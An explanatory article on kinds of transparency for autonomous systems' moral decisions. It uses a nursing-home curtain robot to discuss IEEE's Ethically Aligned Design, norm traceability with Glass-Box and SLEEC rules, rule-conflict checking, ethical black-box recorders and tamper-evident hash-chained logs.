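# Senses of Transparency for Moral Decision-Making by Autonomous Systems

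## Where the four senses come from

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. When such a system works among people, it is subject to their norms. A norm is a community's instruction to act, or not to act, in a certain way in a certain context. People often demand that such a system be "transparent", but they mean different things by the word, and a system can meet one of these demands but not another.

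A care robot in a nursing home illustrates the differences. An undressed resident tells the robot to open the curtains. The robot leaves them shut and says that "the curtains cannot be opened while you, the user, are undressed". Townsend and colleagues (2022) give this example in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, which presents a method for deriving concrete rules for machines by specifying general principles for a particular setting. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), a later paper on translating such rules into classical logic, gives the rule as a default with exceptions. By default, the robot opens the curtains on request. If the user is undressed, it refuses and gives the reason. A further exception has the robot open the curtains after all if the user is distressed. The exceptions are meant to settle norm conflicts, in which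 no available action satisfies every applicable norm. Here the robot must either disobey the resident or expose them to anyone passing the window.

Several people might question the refusal. The resident's daughter may ask which norm this is and who put it there (traceability). An inspector may ask whether the robot always follows it, even at night with the lights off (verifiability). A visitor hearing its gentle voice may wonder whether the robot has any grasp of embarrassment or only appears to (non-deception). The resident may want to know why the curtains are still closed (intelligibility). The spoken refusal answers only the resident's question. It could even be a recording that plays whenever the curtain motor jams, in which case it would not give the resident the real reason.

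### The IEEE document

The four names come from *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of recommendations from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association with more than 400,000 members. IEEE published version 1 in December 2016 and version 2 in December 2017, both as drafts for public comment, and then published what it called the first edition in 2019. Over a hundred people worked on version 1, according to IEEE, and readers sent in more than two hundred pages of comments. Version 2 still labelled its advice "candidate recommendations". *Ethically Aligned Design* records the consensus of committees, reports no experiments of its own, and is not binding. Its four senses are best read as a careful classification of the kinds of transparency people ask for.

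The four senses appear in the chapter on embedding values. Its committee chose to work with norms because nobody could yet build a computational structure that corresponds to a value such as fairness or autonomy. Norms are easier because people display them in their behaviour and an engineer can write them as obligations and prohibitions. They still need numbers, such as a distance for a robot that must not stand too close to people, or a threshold for "undressed" for the curtain robot.

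The committee then sets out three steps. Designers identify the norms of the community in which the system will work, implement those norms in the system, and evaluate whether the system conforms to them. For the curtain robot, identification means finding out what the residents and staff of this nursing home expect, including the residents who speak up least. Implementation means turning those expectations into software, and evaluation means comparing the robot's actual refusals with the norm. Designers have to repeat the steps because norms change and the first round will miss some.

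Transparency comes under implementation, which is a slightly odd place for it because traceability also involves the earlier step of identification, and verifiability is a large part of evaluation. The committee partly acknowledges this by including traceability and verifiability among its measures for evaluating a system, as technical variables, along with understandable explanations as a user-level variable.

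### The four definitions

IEEE offers the four as illustrations of a "broad range" of transparency, so the list makes no claim to be complete.

An engineering process is traceable if an inspector can follow each norm from the point where designers identified it to the finished system, and can see which norms the designers implemented, for which contexts, and how they resolved conflicts, for instance by giving norms priority weights. In the nursing home, an inspector could find the place in the software where "undressed" outranks the resident's order. IEEE adds that an open process may expose biases, such as racism or sexism, that designers built in unintentionally.

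Verifiability concerns whether the system's decisions match the norms it ought to follow. If those decisions are represented explicitly and exactly, engineers can use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of the system satisfies a precisely stated property. If a system cannot put every step of its reasoning into human terms, the committee asks for at least a log of its ethical reasoning that others can inspect later. A log is much weaker than a proof because it can show that the system's past decisions were correct, but not that its future ones will be.

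Honest design concerns a machine's appearance, which should let the user infer its actual capacities. The phrase comes from the German designer Dieter Rams, for whom an honest design "does not make a product more innovative, powerful or valuable than it really is". IEEE worries that people quickly infer human-like mental and social capacities from a human-like look, so a robot that displays an emotion misleads them if nothing in its internal state corresponds to it. The committee places the responsibility on the designer.

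Intelligibility means that an ordinary person can understand why the system decided as it did. IEEE wants the system to explain its reasoning when a user asks and, ideally, also when it detects that the user is confused. The explanation should use ordinary human reasoning, without incomprehensible technical detail. If the system cannot explain an action, technicians or designers should be available to do so. The committee supports this by citing the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation for a right to an explanation of automated decisions, though the words it quotes come from a recital, which guides interpretation of the law but is not binding by itself.

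The recommendation that follows is stricter than the definitions. Systems with embedded norms "must have a high level of transparency" in all four senses, and the recommendation strengthens verifiability to "mathematical verifiability of their reasoning". Read literally, it requires something that the committee itself doubts trained systems can provide. A few pages later, in the discussion of evaluation, the committee acknowledges that transparency can be severely limited in systems that learn from large data sets, because evaluators may have no access to the data, or the algorithm may be proprietary or too complex for a common-sense explanation. For such systems, IEEE suggests tests against a set of scenarios and adds that confidence in the result must match the strength of the method.

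### How the list changed between versions

Version 1 of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) does not list the four senses. Its committee on values distinguished two levels of transparency: what the system conveys to its user during an interaction, and what a third party such as a regulator or accident investigator needs to evaluate the system as a whole. The committee on general principles distinguished more audiences, from users and certifiers to courts and the wider public, and proposed a "why-did-you-do-that button" for household robots. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) also starts from the people who need the information.

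Version 1 already used the word "traceability", but to mean the possibility of discovering the root cause of a harm after the event. The most traceable system in that sense was one with a recorder like an aircraft's black box. Investigating an accident requires different material from tracing a norm forwards from its source, so anyone who quotes IEEE on traceability should check which version they are quoting.

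The four senses first appeared in version 2, which had "nondeception" in place of honest design. Nondeception was broader because it included a prohibition on lying, and the committee raised the example of a robot that plays poker, a game in which bluffing is part of honest play. The first edition no longer contains the passage on lying, and the recommendation covers only honesty in "appearance-based signals".

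Honest design covers only the part of non-deception that concerns appearance, so a system can satisfy it and still lie. Suppose the care robot is a plain grey box with no face, and it answers the undressed resident with the lie "the curtain rail is broken". The robot passes the test of honest design because its appearance doesn't suggest any ability it lacks. It still violates non-deception in the full sense, which requires that a system neither lie nor create false beliefs about itself or the world.

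The revision kept intelligibility despite an objection. In IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*, a collection of public comments on version 2, the engineer Emil Vlad argued that a design may be totally transparent and still be unintelligible to humans. He gave the example of deep neural networks, which compute through very many learned numerical connections. He reasoned that people turn to AI for problems beyond human ability, so the solutions may also be beyond them. He preferred to treat this as a trade-off between risk and benefit in which the affected people take part. Vlad is right that an open design does not guarantee understanding, and this is a good reason to keep the senses separate. His argument is weaker for decisions like the one about the curtains, because the task is easy for a human carer and the right reason for refusing can be stated in one sentence, however complex the machinery that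 produced the refusal.

### Three ways to implement norms

How transparent a system can be in any of these senses depends on how its designers put the norms in. IEEE follows the philosophers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen in distinguishing top-down (rule-based), bottom-up (trained) and hybrid approaches.

In a rule-based system, the designers write the norms in symbols, and a program reasons with them. Charisi and colleagues describe one such controller, by Dennis and others, which holds an "ethical policy", a complete ranking of abstract principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". Other components label each possible action with the principles it would violate, and the controller picks the least unethical action under the ranking. Suppose a care robot of this design ranked privacy above obedience. Opening the curtains would be labelled as violating privacy and refusing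 as violating obedience, so the robot would refuse.

An advantage of such a system is that its designers settle the norms, and can check them, before anyone uses it. But general principles are abstract, and *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* identifies two problems with them. They are hard to apply to particular cases, and there is no consensus, among philosophers or the public, on which ones to use. Perception is also a problem, because the program reasons with statements that are true or false while sensors deliver continuous values. The system has to turn a camera image into the statement "the user is undressed", and as Charisi and colleagues point out, designers can usually build in only one interpretation of a term whose meaning shifts with context. The rule does not cover a resident who is in a dressing gown or half under a blanket, for example.

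A trained system learns its behaviour from data. Fisher, List and colleagues compare this process to the upbringing of a child in *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a 2016 seminar. Training doesn't require a complete formal theory of morality, which nobody has. It does require many examples labelled with the right judgments, and people disagree about those judgments. Training is also slow and error-prone, and designers may have to repeat it for each new system. One method is to reward a program for the more moral of two actions and punish it for the other. The norm then exists only as a tendency in the program's behaviour and isn't written anywhere in its code.

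Some learning methods produce a norm that people can read. Anderson and Anderson, in work that Charisi and colleagues summarise, gave a program pairs of actions in which one was more ethical than the other, with whole-number scores for how much each action involved harm, benefit or respect for autonomy. The program extracted an explicit rule from these cases. But someone must choose the features and score the cases by hand, and trained systems generally do not produce such a rule. Fisher and colleagues contrast symbolic rules, which allow formal verification at least in principle, with systems that learned their morality from large amounts of data and may be unable to explain why their actions are moral.

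Hybrid systems combine the two, and IEEE's main example is the ethical governor, a separate component that checks proposed actions against norms and blocks or replaces some of them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin developed the idea for military robots. In the nursing home, a trained component might propose opening the curtains because obedience usually pleased residents in its training data. The governor would detect that this breaks the rule on undressed users and replace the proposal with the refusal and its explanation. IEEE also mentions the reverse arrangement, in which the system learns many of its norms from data but selects actions using a logic that engineers can verify.

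The governor is attractive because it puts the norms in one small part that people can read and test, even if the rest of the system is opaque. However, it depends on accurate information. If a trained vision system misjudges whether the user is undressed, the governor can produce the wrong result even when its rule is flawless. IEEE wants designers to identify a few strict norms that a system should never violate and to have such a component monitor them continuously, with the power to shut the system down or restrict it. It wants the component to be understandable, extremely reliable and secure against intruders, and suggests that it should not adapt its own parameters while running.

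The one reservation the committee attaches to its list also concerns security. The committee writes, in a single sentence, that transparency to all parties may not always be advisable, such as for the security programs that keep a system from being hacked. It cites "Accountable Algorithms", a law review article by Joshua Kroll and others, for this point.

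## Traceability from a written norm to the finished system

The resident's daughter wants to know which norm keeps the curtains shut and who put it into the robot. Software engineers answer the same questions about ordinary programs with trace links, which are recorded connections between the steps of development. One link runs from a source, such as a law or a customer's request, to the requirement that engineers drew from it. Others run from the requirement to the code and from the code to a test. Engineers can follow the links forwards to check whether a norm was implemented, or backwards to find where a behaviour came from. Missing links also help them find regulations that the developers forgot or ignored, and code that does something nobody is on record as wanting.

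Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Governance by Glass-Box* that developers in regulated industries already keep such records, mapping new features and bug reports to code changes for accreditation under ISO 9001, a standard for quality management. Norms are harder to trace than features because their sources are vaguer. "Respect dignity," for example, names no action, so somebody has to decide what it requires of a machine with a camera and control over the curtains. If nobody writes that decision down, even tidy code can't be traced back to the norm.

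### The Glass-Box approach

Aler Tubella and colleagues designed their method for systems that outsiders cannot inspect because the model is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. They surround the system with a "glass box", a set of explicit limits on its inputs and outputs.

In the first stage, interpretation, designers and stakeholders turn values into norms and norms into requirements. They record each step down from a value as a statement of the form "X counts as Y in context C". Logicians have formalised this relation, so a program could reason with it. A second relation links each requirement back to the norm or value "for the sake of" which designers impose it. Together, the two relations provide trace links in both directions.

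The paper's example is a bank's system for deciding on mortgages. The value is fairness, which here means at least three things: fairness between the bank and the customer, between customers, and over time. For the first, one norm might be to grant any mortgage below 70% of what a forced sale of the property would bring, since the bank could then recover its money. Another might be to grant a mortgage if the monthly payments stay under 30% of the customer's expected income. For fairness between customers, the bank might give the same decision to people in the same five-year age bracket whose monthly incomes differ by no more than $100, on loans that differ by no more than $5,000. The figures are only illustrations, but critics can challenge such norms once they are written down. For example, if the bank counts expected income over ten years instead of one, it favours people with permanent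 jobs, and critics can trace that bias to the written norm.

Privacy, however, is a reason to limit what the bank may ask. The bank would like to know, for example, whether a couple expecting a child plans to go part-time, which would cut their income to 75% of its present level. The compromise in the example is that customers tell the bank exactly what they already tell the tax agency. The corresponding requirement restricts the system's inputs to data of that kind.

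In the observation stage, someone checks the requirements by formal verification, simulation or monitoring. Monitoring needs no knowledge of the system's internals, so the same box fits a neural network and a rule-based program. But a machine must be able to check the requirements quickly, which rules out some attractive norms. The 30% rule is easy to check for a single applicant, whereas "similar customers get the same decision" means comparing each decision with all the earlier ones. Limits on interest rates are also awkward. A ceiling of 1.5 times the central bank's rate works until that rate falls to zero. A ceiling of the central bank's rate plus two points still works at zero, but may be too loose to guarantee much fairness.

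When an output breaks a limit, an inspector can trace the limit back to the norm and the value behind it, but can't trace the output to its cause inside the system. A network that stays within every limit may still turn people down for reasons that nobody wrote down or would defend. The approach was also only a sketch in 2019, and Aler Tubella and colleagues left a formal language for the requirements, and any working glass box, to later research.

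### SLEEC rules and how tools find their faults

Researchers at the University of York and their collaborators have developed the language further. Their SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) have the form "when [trigger] then [response] unless [exception] then [other response]". Triggers and responses are events, such as a request to open the curtains. Exceptions depend on "measures", facts the robot can look up, such as whether the user is undressed. A response can have a deadline.

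Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe the whole process. Developers list what the robot can do, write the rules with stakeholders, check the rules against one another, build them into the robot, and verify the result. If a stage can't succeed even after revisions, they want the developers to cancel the robot, and they count that as a good outcome.

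Their example is a home-care robot. If the smoke alarm sounds, it must call emergency support within two minutes. If the user is on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case it must not call during those four minutes. These rules can conflict, even though each looks sensible alone. If a user falls and refuses help, and the alarm sounds a minute later, the robot must call by the third minute but may not call before the fourth. The second rule is also faulty because an unconscious user cannot assent, so the robot must leave that person on the floor for four minutes without calling anyone.

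Calinescu and colleagues repair the first fault by shortening the ban to one minute. To repair the second, they apply the ban only if the user is responsive, so the robot needs a new ability to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether the user answers.

The first repair also weakened a person's refusal of help, which now binds the robot for only one minute. After that, no rule forbids the call. An exception for fire would have removed the conflict while leaving the refusal fully binding in other cases. The repair was therefore partly a decision about how much weight a person's refusal should carry, and a good trace would record that decision.

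The same paper shows, probably by accident, why the link from rule to code matters. It describes the finished safeguard as letting the robot make the call only if the user assents or something more urgent, such as the smoke alarm, takes priority. This description omits the condition about the user's responsiveness. The wording may just be loose, but a robot built to it would again leave an unconscious user without help. An engineer who traced the corrected rule into the code would catch the omission.

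Two kinds of tool look for faults among the rules themselves. One translates the rules into a formal language for timed processes and compares them in pairs. The other, LEGOS-SLEEC, checks the rule set as a whole. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) explains how LEGOS-SLEEC works, using rules about curtains as an example. Suppose one rule requires a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request from a dressed user, and another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after any request. The tool translates both rules into logic, adds the statement that a dressed user makes a request, and uses a solver to search for a course of events that satisfies all three. The solver proves that none exists, so the rules conflict. The tool then highlights the clauses used in that proof in the original rules, so the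 people who wrote them can trace the conflict back to their own wording.

Redundancy works in a similar way. If a request always makes the robot send a signal, and the signal always makes the curtains open within 20 minutes, a separate rule that they open within 30 minutes adds nothing. If the 20 minutes were changed to 40, the rule would be needed again.

Some conflicts depend on timing. Suppose the robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling support, but must keep them shut for 30 minutes after a request. If the call and the request come together, the robot can obey both rules by opening the curtains in the last ten minutes. If the request comes ten minutes after the call, the ban lasts until the deadline and the robot cannot obey both, a conflict few people would notice by reading the rules.

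The tool also looks for rule sets that are insufficient, because they permit some harm, or too restrictive, because they block something the robot is meant to do. People must first list these harms and purposes. For example, the tool will find the problem of the unconscious user if, and only if, someone has listed "call help for an unresponsive person".

In nine case studies, Feng and colleagues report 62 faults among 233 rules. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues report 40 in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) for what appears to be the same set, and do not explain the difference. The ethicist, lawyer and others who wrote the rules were co-authors of the 2024 paper but did not build the method. The figures are good evidence that rules written by careful people contain faults that a machine can find. They are weaker evidence of how many faults the machine misses, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their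 check for timing conflicts covers only some such conflicts.

Kolyakov and colleagues also tried an improved version on a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor, too small a group to settle much. All four resolved faults faster with it, partly because its reports of conflicts left out more than 80% of the robot's readings as irrelevant. When it listed more than four possibly relevant rules, though, it helped little more than reading all the rules.

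### The curtain rule from source to test

Townsend and colleagues derive the curtain rule step by step, so it can be traced from its source. They use dignity to show how one norm branches in adult care. They cite regulation 10 of the 2014 regulations under Britain's Health and Social Care Act 2008, which in their summary requires treatment that ensures privacy and autonomy, among other things. The conflict over the curtains is already present in this regulation, because it requires both privacy and autonomy.

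A robot can't act on a principle directly, so Townsend and colleagues give each principle a proxy, an actionable stand-in. For example, following the user's instructions is a proxy for autonomy, and shielding an undressed user from view is one for privacy. They then match the proxies to the robot's abilities. Voice recognition lets it take instructions, and a connection to the home's automation system lets it move the curtains to shield the user.

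The first version of the rule is based only on autonomy: the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. After a review raises a privacy concern, an exception is added under which the robot refuses if the user is undressed and says why. Townsend and colleagues rate this exception as good for privacy and explainability but bad for autonomy and psychological health. Because a resident may become highly distressed when the robot refuses, a second exception has the robot open the curtains in that case, which reverses the ratings for autonomy, psychological health and privacy. The order of the exceptions sets the priority, so privacy outranks the request and severe distress outranks privacy.

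The second exception also requires the robot to recognise distress, and a system that reads emotions may trigger a legal duty to tell the user about it. Townsend and colleagues therefore list a further rule that the robot must inform the user.

Before this English rule can be coded, someone has to settle what its words mean. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* notes that "tells" means "asks" when the user does it and "says" when the robot does. "Unless" is harder to interpret. People tend to take "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" to mean that the curtains stay shut if the user is undressed. On the strict reading that the paper adopts from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, the sentence covers only a user who is not undressed, and the words after "in which case" alone determine what happens otherwise. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) objects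 that treating "unless" as a logical connective in this way leads to inconsistencies when there are several exceptions, and restates the curtain rule to avoid them.

After these choices, the rule becomes three conditionals, which run as a few lines of code. The tests feed in a situation and check which obligations come out:

| Situation when the user asks | Obligation |
|---|---|
| Dressed | Open the curtains |
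| Undressed, not highly distressed | Keep them shut and give the reason |
| Undressed, highly distressed | Open the curtains |

The paper also checks that no extra obligations appear, for instance that a dressed and distressed user does not hear the refusal as well.

The trace from regulation to test is now complete, and it passes. But the code contains a decision that is not in the rule. The program has a fact for "dressed" but none for "undressed", and it treats the user as undressed whenever the "dressed" fact is missing. If the camera fails, the robot will refuse a fully dressed resident and say that the resident is undressed. By contrast, the purely logical version of the rule yields no obligation without information about clothing or distress. Erring towards privacy may well be right, but this default came from the programming language, and no ethicist or carer chose it.

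A rule's history is easily lost when later papers reuse it. Feng and colleagues demonstrate their checker on a shortened version in which the robot opens the curtains within 30 minutes "unless underDressed", with nothing after the exception. In the SLEEC language, an exception without a response switches the rule off, so the robot may open the curtains while the user is undressed. This version is only a demonstration, and the tool would report the gap if someone listed exposure as a harm. The papers also disagree about whether the rule is a legal one. Townsend and colleagues class both exceptions as "Ethical, Social", whereas Kolyakov and colleagues introduce the rule as an example of a legal requirement and cite the website of a project on hospital triage for it.

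### What a single rule leaves out, and who chooses

Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that a set of rules about privacy need not capture everything that respect for privacy involves. For example, people can usually waive their own privacy, but the curtain rule has no exception for a calm resident who says "I know, and I don't mind". An undressed resident can get the curtains opened only by becoming highly distressed, so the rule gives less weight to a calm request than to severe distress. This would matter for a patient Feng and colleagues mention, who has claustrophobia and insists on open curtains while dressing.

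Another rule in the 2022 paper has the robot close the curtains when it dresses someone, unless the room is on the third floor or above, presumably because nobody can see in at that height. The rule about requests has no such exception. On the fourth floor, the robot could therefore dress a resident with the curtains open, but would refuse a request to open them if they were shut. A conflict checker would not flag these rules, because the robot can obey both. A person who traced both rules back to privacy would see that they assume different things about when someone is exposed.

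Townsend and colleagues want stakeholders, including users, carers, lawyers and ethicists, to make these choices, and they decline to rank the principles in advance. In their proof-of-concept example, however, the researchers themselves judge that distress outweighs privacy. Engineers make smaller choices that can matter as much, such as how upset a voice must sound to count as "highly distressed". Aler Tubella and colleagues want developers to document who took part in identifying the values, as well as the result. IEEE wants documentation of how a system resolves norm conflicts to be available to users, the community and outside evaluators. The most useful part of the trace for the daughter is the record of the meeting, because she can learn from the code that distress outranks privacy, but not who decided this or whether any resident attended.

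### Tracing norms in trained systems

In a trained system, norms shape behaviour through the training data. Calinescu and colleagues therefore propose that engineers label training situations by whether they satisfy or violate a rule, for example falls with and without the user's assent. The engineers would also install the same rules as guardrails, which are separate checks on the robot's decisions, much like an ethical governor.

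An inspector could then trace a rule to its guardrail and read the code. The inspector could also trace the rule to its training examples, but no further, because training combines all the examples into one large set of numbers. Calinescu and colleagues list traceability as an open problem because someone has to map concepts such as consent onto low-level actions. They describe the training step but don't measure how well a robot trained this way follows the rules.

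Companies that build large language models have begun to publish their norms as prose. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Microsoft released a draft code of conduct in September 2026 that it had not yet used in training. Anyone can read in these documents what each company wants from its model, so they provide a starting point for tracing a norm to the finished system.

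A developer can train a model on a document like this directly, or on sample conversations that people or other models wrote to fit it. Human or automated graders can also score the model's answers against the document, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. All of these methods adjust a very large number of numerical connections by small amounts. Each connection contributes to many different answers, and no group of connections corresponds to a particular sentence of the document.

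If a developer deletes the line about distress from the curtain program, the robot will refuse a distressed resident the next time one asks, but deleting a sentence about privacy from a language model's norm document does not change a model that has already been trained. To learn what the sentence did, the developer would have to train the model again without it and compare the two versions. Even that comparison may not isolate the sentence's effect, because other sentences and the rest of the training data may have had the same effect.

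Researchers also work backwards from a behaviour to the data. They can search the training text for passages that resemble an answer, which shows where the model could have picked it up but not that it did. They can also estimate how the answer would have changed without a given example. This is closer to what an inspector wants, but for large models it relies on approximations, because retraining once per example would take too much computation. Even if the method identifies the twenty conversations that did most to make a robot refuse, the inspector can't connect them to a norm without the developer's record of which sentence each one was meant to teach. A developer could keep such records with little effort, and labels like those of Calinescu and colleagues are one way to do it. The link from norm to example would then be documented, though the link from example to behaviour would still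 be an estimate.

The Glass-Box avoids the problem by staying outside the model, and it suits norms with a number in them. It fits less well where the output is free text. A monitor can easily check whether a monthly payment exceeds 30% of income. To check whether an answer respects someone's dignity, it would need a judge, probably another trained model, whose own norms would be just as hard to trace. (Whether models actually follow their published documents is a matter for testing.)

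### When norms change after deployment

All these links describe a system at one moment, but IEEE expects the system's norms to keep changing after deployment. A norm's priority, its wording or a number in it may change. In the nursing home, the staff might decide that distress should override privacy sooner, that a dressing gown counts as dressed, or that the distress detector should react to a quieter voice. Adjusting the detector also changes when the curtains open, even though it looks like routine maintenance.

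IEEE recommends that changes to a system's norms be transparent to users, designers and community representatives, and warns against letting a system learn new norms without public or expert review. In some cases, a record that users can consult is enough, and the system need not announce the change. In others, an announcement and a discussion with the designer may be appropriate, or the system may propose a change and leave the decision to a community panel. IEEE leaves the choice to best practice that has yet to develop. In a nursing home, a record would be of little use to a resident with dementia, so the home would probably need to tell families directly.

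Changes can also break rules that used to fit together. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that monitors a patient's vital signs outdoors. If, during monitoring, the patient restricts their consent to tracking, continuing would violate the new consent but stopping would defeat the goal of monitoring, so the controller gets stuck. LEGOS-SLEEC identifies the conflicting rules, which the developers can trace back to the values and trade-offs they recorded earlier. They can then see that repairing the program means choosing between the patient's consent and the patient's health.

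Guardrails are easier to update than trained behaviour. Calinescu and colleagues keep theirs separate from the rest of the robot so that engineers can revise them without retraining everything. Engineers must still recheck the whole rule set after each revision. The paper also leaves open how a robot could adapt its norms while running and keep its formal guarantees. Language models take longer to update. A company can edit its norm document in an afternoon, but the models already in use keep the behaviour they learned until the company retrains them. Readers cannot tell whether a new sentence in the document describes the current model or a future one unless the company also publishes which version went into which model.

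## Records of what the system decided

The resident's daughter can use trace links to find the rule that keeps the curtains shut. To learn why they stayed shut last Tuesday, she needs a record of what the robot did that morning. The log of ethical reasoning that IEEE recommends under verifiability would be such a record. According to a summary by PANELFIT, a European project on research ethics and data protection, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) also ask developers to document a system's decisions but call this traceability.

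### The ethical black box

*The case for an ethical black box* (2017), by the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka, proposes that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield adds that the law should require one in all robots and some other AI systems. The name is slightly misleading, because much of what the box stores is ordinary engineering data. Its inventors call it "ethical" because they think it would be unethical to leave it out.

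*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The first record identifies the robot, its maker and the person responsible for it. The second gives the dates of the oldest and newest data. All the others carry a time stamp and hold what the robot sensed, did and decided. They can include motor commands and the positions the motors reached, sensor readings, sound clips, camera stills, the user's commands and the robot's replies. Another field is for a numerical decision code, followed by a reason in words.

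Nearly all of these fields are optional, including the one for decisions, and the reason may be left blank. A maker could therefore comply with the draft without logging the ethical reasoning that IEEE wants. Charisi and colleagues are more specific. They want the recorder to store the internal states of an ethical governor, so that an investigator can find out why the governor made a wrong decision.

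By default, the recorder stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera image every ten. It stores commands and replies as they occur. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest, and the draft sets no minimum period for keeping records. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, note that flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data and some car recorders only 30 seconds. Even a day may be too short in a nursing home, where a family might not hear about a refusal on Tuesday until the weekend. Storage is unlikely to prevent longer retention, since a day of camera stills takes up about 2.7 gigabytes at the image size in the draft's example.

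Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. This rules out a use its designers hoped for, in which a robot answers the question "Why did you just do that?" from its own log. They acknowledge in a footnote that the robot would have to read the recorder to do this.

### A log of the curtain refusal

An invented log of the refusal, with field names from the draft standard, might look like this:

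| Time | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 07:14:00.000 | camF (camera) | Still image from camera 1 |
| 07:14:06.200 | txtC (command) | "Open the curtains" |
| 07:14:06.500 | sysX (maker's own field) | Dressed: no. Highly distressed: no |
| 07:14:06.600 | decC (decision) | Code 0031: user undressed, not highly distressed |
| 07:14:06.700 | txtR (reply) | "The curtains cannot be opened while you, the user, are undressed" |
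| 07:14:08.000 | actD (motor command) | Curtain motor: no movement requested |

An investigator could use these entries to rule out the suspicion that the robot plays the refusal whenever the curtain motor jams. After a jam, the log would contain a command to the motor and a position that did not change, but here the robot never sent a command.

The third entry matters because the curtain program defaults to "undressed". If the camera had failed, the decision code and the spoken reply would have been the same. Only the third entry would have differed, showing no reading instead of "no". The draft has no standard field for a fact like this, so the robot's maker would have to define one.

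The camera image is of limited help because it was taken six seconds before the request, and the resident may have put on a dressing gown in the meantime. The robot may also have based its decision on a later image that the recorder did not keep.

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues recommend using why-because analysis to find a cause from such entries. Investigators link events in a graph and test each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. For the curtain rule, an engineer can answer this question exactly by running the program on the logged facts with "dressed" changed to "yes".

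The same paper works through an invented accident. Rose, an elderly woman, falls from a chair in her kitchen, and her care robot fails to call for help. The robot's log of the previous 24 hours does not record the fall. It does record repeated losses of connection to the hub that links the robot to the sensors in her home, faulty readings from the robot's own sensors, and several spoken requests for help with the connection. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall and could not detect it because both sources of data had failed. They learn from the cleaner that the robot was wiped with disinfectant every week, which probably caused the sensor faults. They recommend adding a backup connection and having the robot report such faults to an engineer instead of to Rose.

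### Staged accidents

RoboTIPS, the research project behind the draft standard, has tested the recorder in three mock investigations. The first used a scenario like Rose's and a Pepper robot, a humanoid about the height of a child. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes the April 2022 pilot, in which only the volunteer who played the injured resident knew the whole scenario. Two investigators examined the scene and the log, interviewed sometimes unreliable witnesses, and correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. The investigators at the full event in July also succeeded. In June 2023, another team used a log and witness statements to find out why a toy robot dog had begun to misbehave, in a scenario that included a software virus.

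*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of the third exercise. A volunteer playing a warehouse worker called Paul wore a powered frame that helps the arms to lift. The recorder took twelve values a second, six from the system that reads the wearer's muscle signals and six on the position, force and temperature of the elbows. In the story, Paul scuffles with a colleague, who falls. Paul later goes back to work alone, and a box drops on his face.

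The investigators firmly concluded that the frame had lost power in the second accident, because every value in the log had dropped to zero. The organisers had in fact cut the power. The investigators were much less sure whether Paul had used the frame to push his colleague during the scuffle. The log contained no arm movement at the time, which suggested that he had not, but a fault that day had kept the muscle readings out of the log.

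The paper calls the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power loss. It later recommends that the recorder also store a regular "heartbeat" signal showing that the robot is on and working, because a row of zeros could equally come from a broken recorder. The second view is better. The investigators also found the raw data hard to read and wished they had looked at them before the interviews, though they saw a risk in reading the data first, since a log is persuasive but records only part of what happened.

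These exercises are encouraging but weak evidence for how much the recorder adds. None included a second team working without the log, and the recorder's developers ran all of them. The faults were also simple, such as a loss of power. No investigator had to work out why a robot had put one norm above another, so a log of ethical reasoning has not yet been tested in this way.

### How hash chains reveal tampering

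A log is of little use to the daughter if the nursing home or the maker can secretly change it. Engineers can make changes detectable with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the data that does not reveal them. SHA-256, a common method, turns a text of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing one comma in the text produces a very different fingerprint. Nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

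In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new record and the previous fingerprint together. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the records and *H* is the hash function, then

*h*₁ = *H*(*r*₁), and *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ) for every later record.

Suppose the camera failed, and someone at the company changes the third entry from "no reading" to "Dressed: no". The third fingerprint no longer matches its entry. If the person recalculates it, the fourth no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting or moving an entry has the same effect.

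A person who controls the whole log can change a record and quickly recalculate every fingerprint, so someone outside the company needs to keep copies of the fingerprints. If the robot sends its latest fingerprint to a regulator every hour, the company cannot change anything recorded before the last one was sent without causing a mismatch. It could still rewrite later records, so it is better to send fingerprints often. The regulator learns nothing about the resident from the fingerprint.

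The draft standard for the black box requires less than this. Each record ends with a checksum, a number calculated from the record's contents by a non-cryptographic method. The checksum detects accidental damage, but a dishonest owner can edit a record and calculate a new checksum to match.

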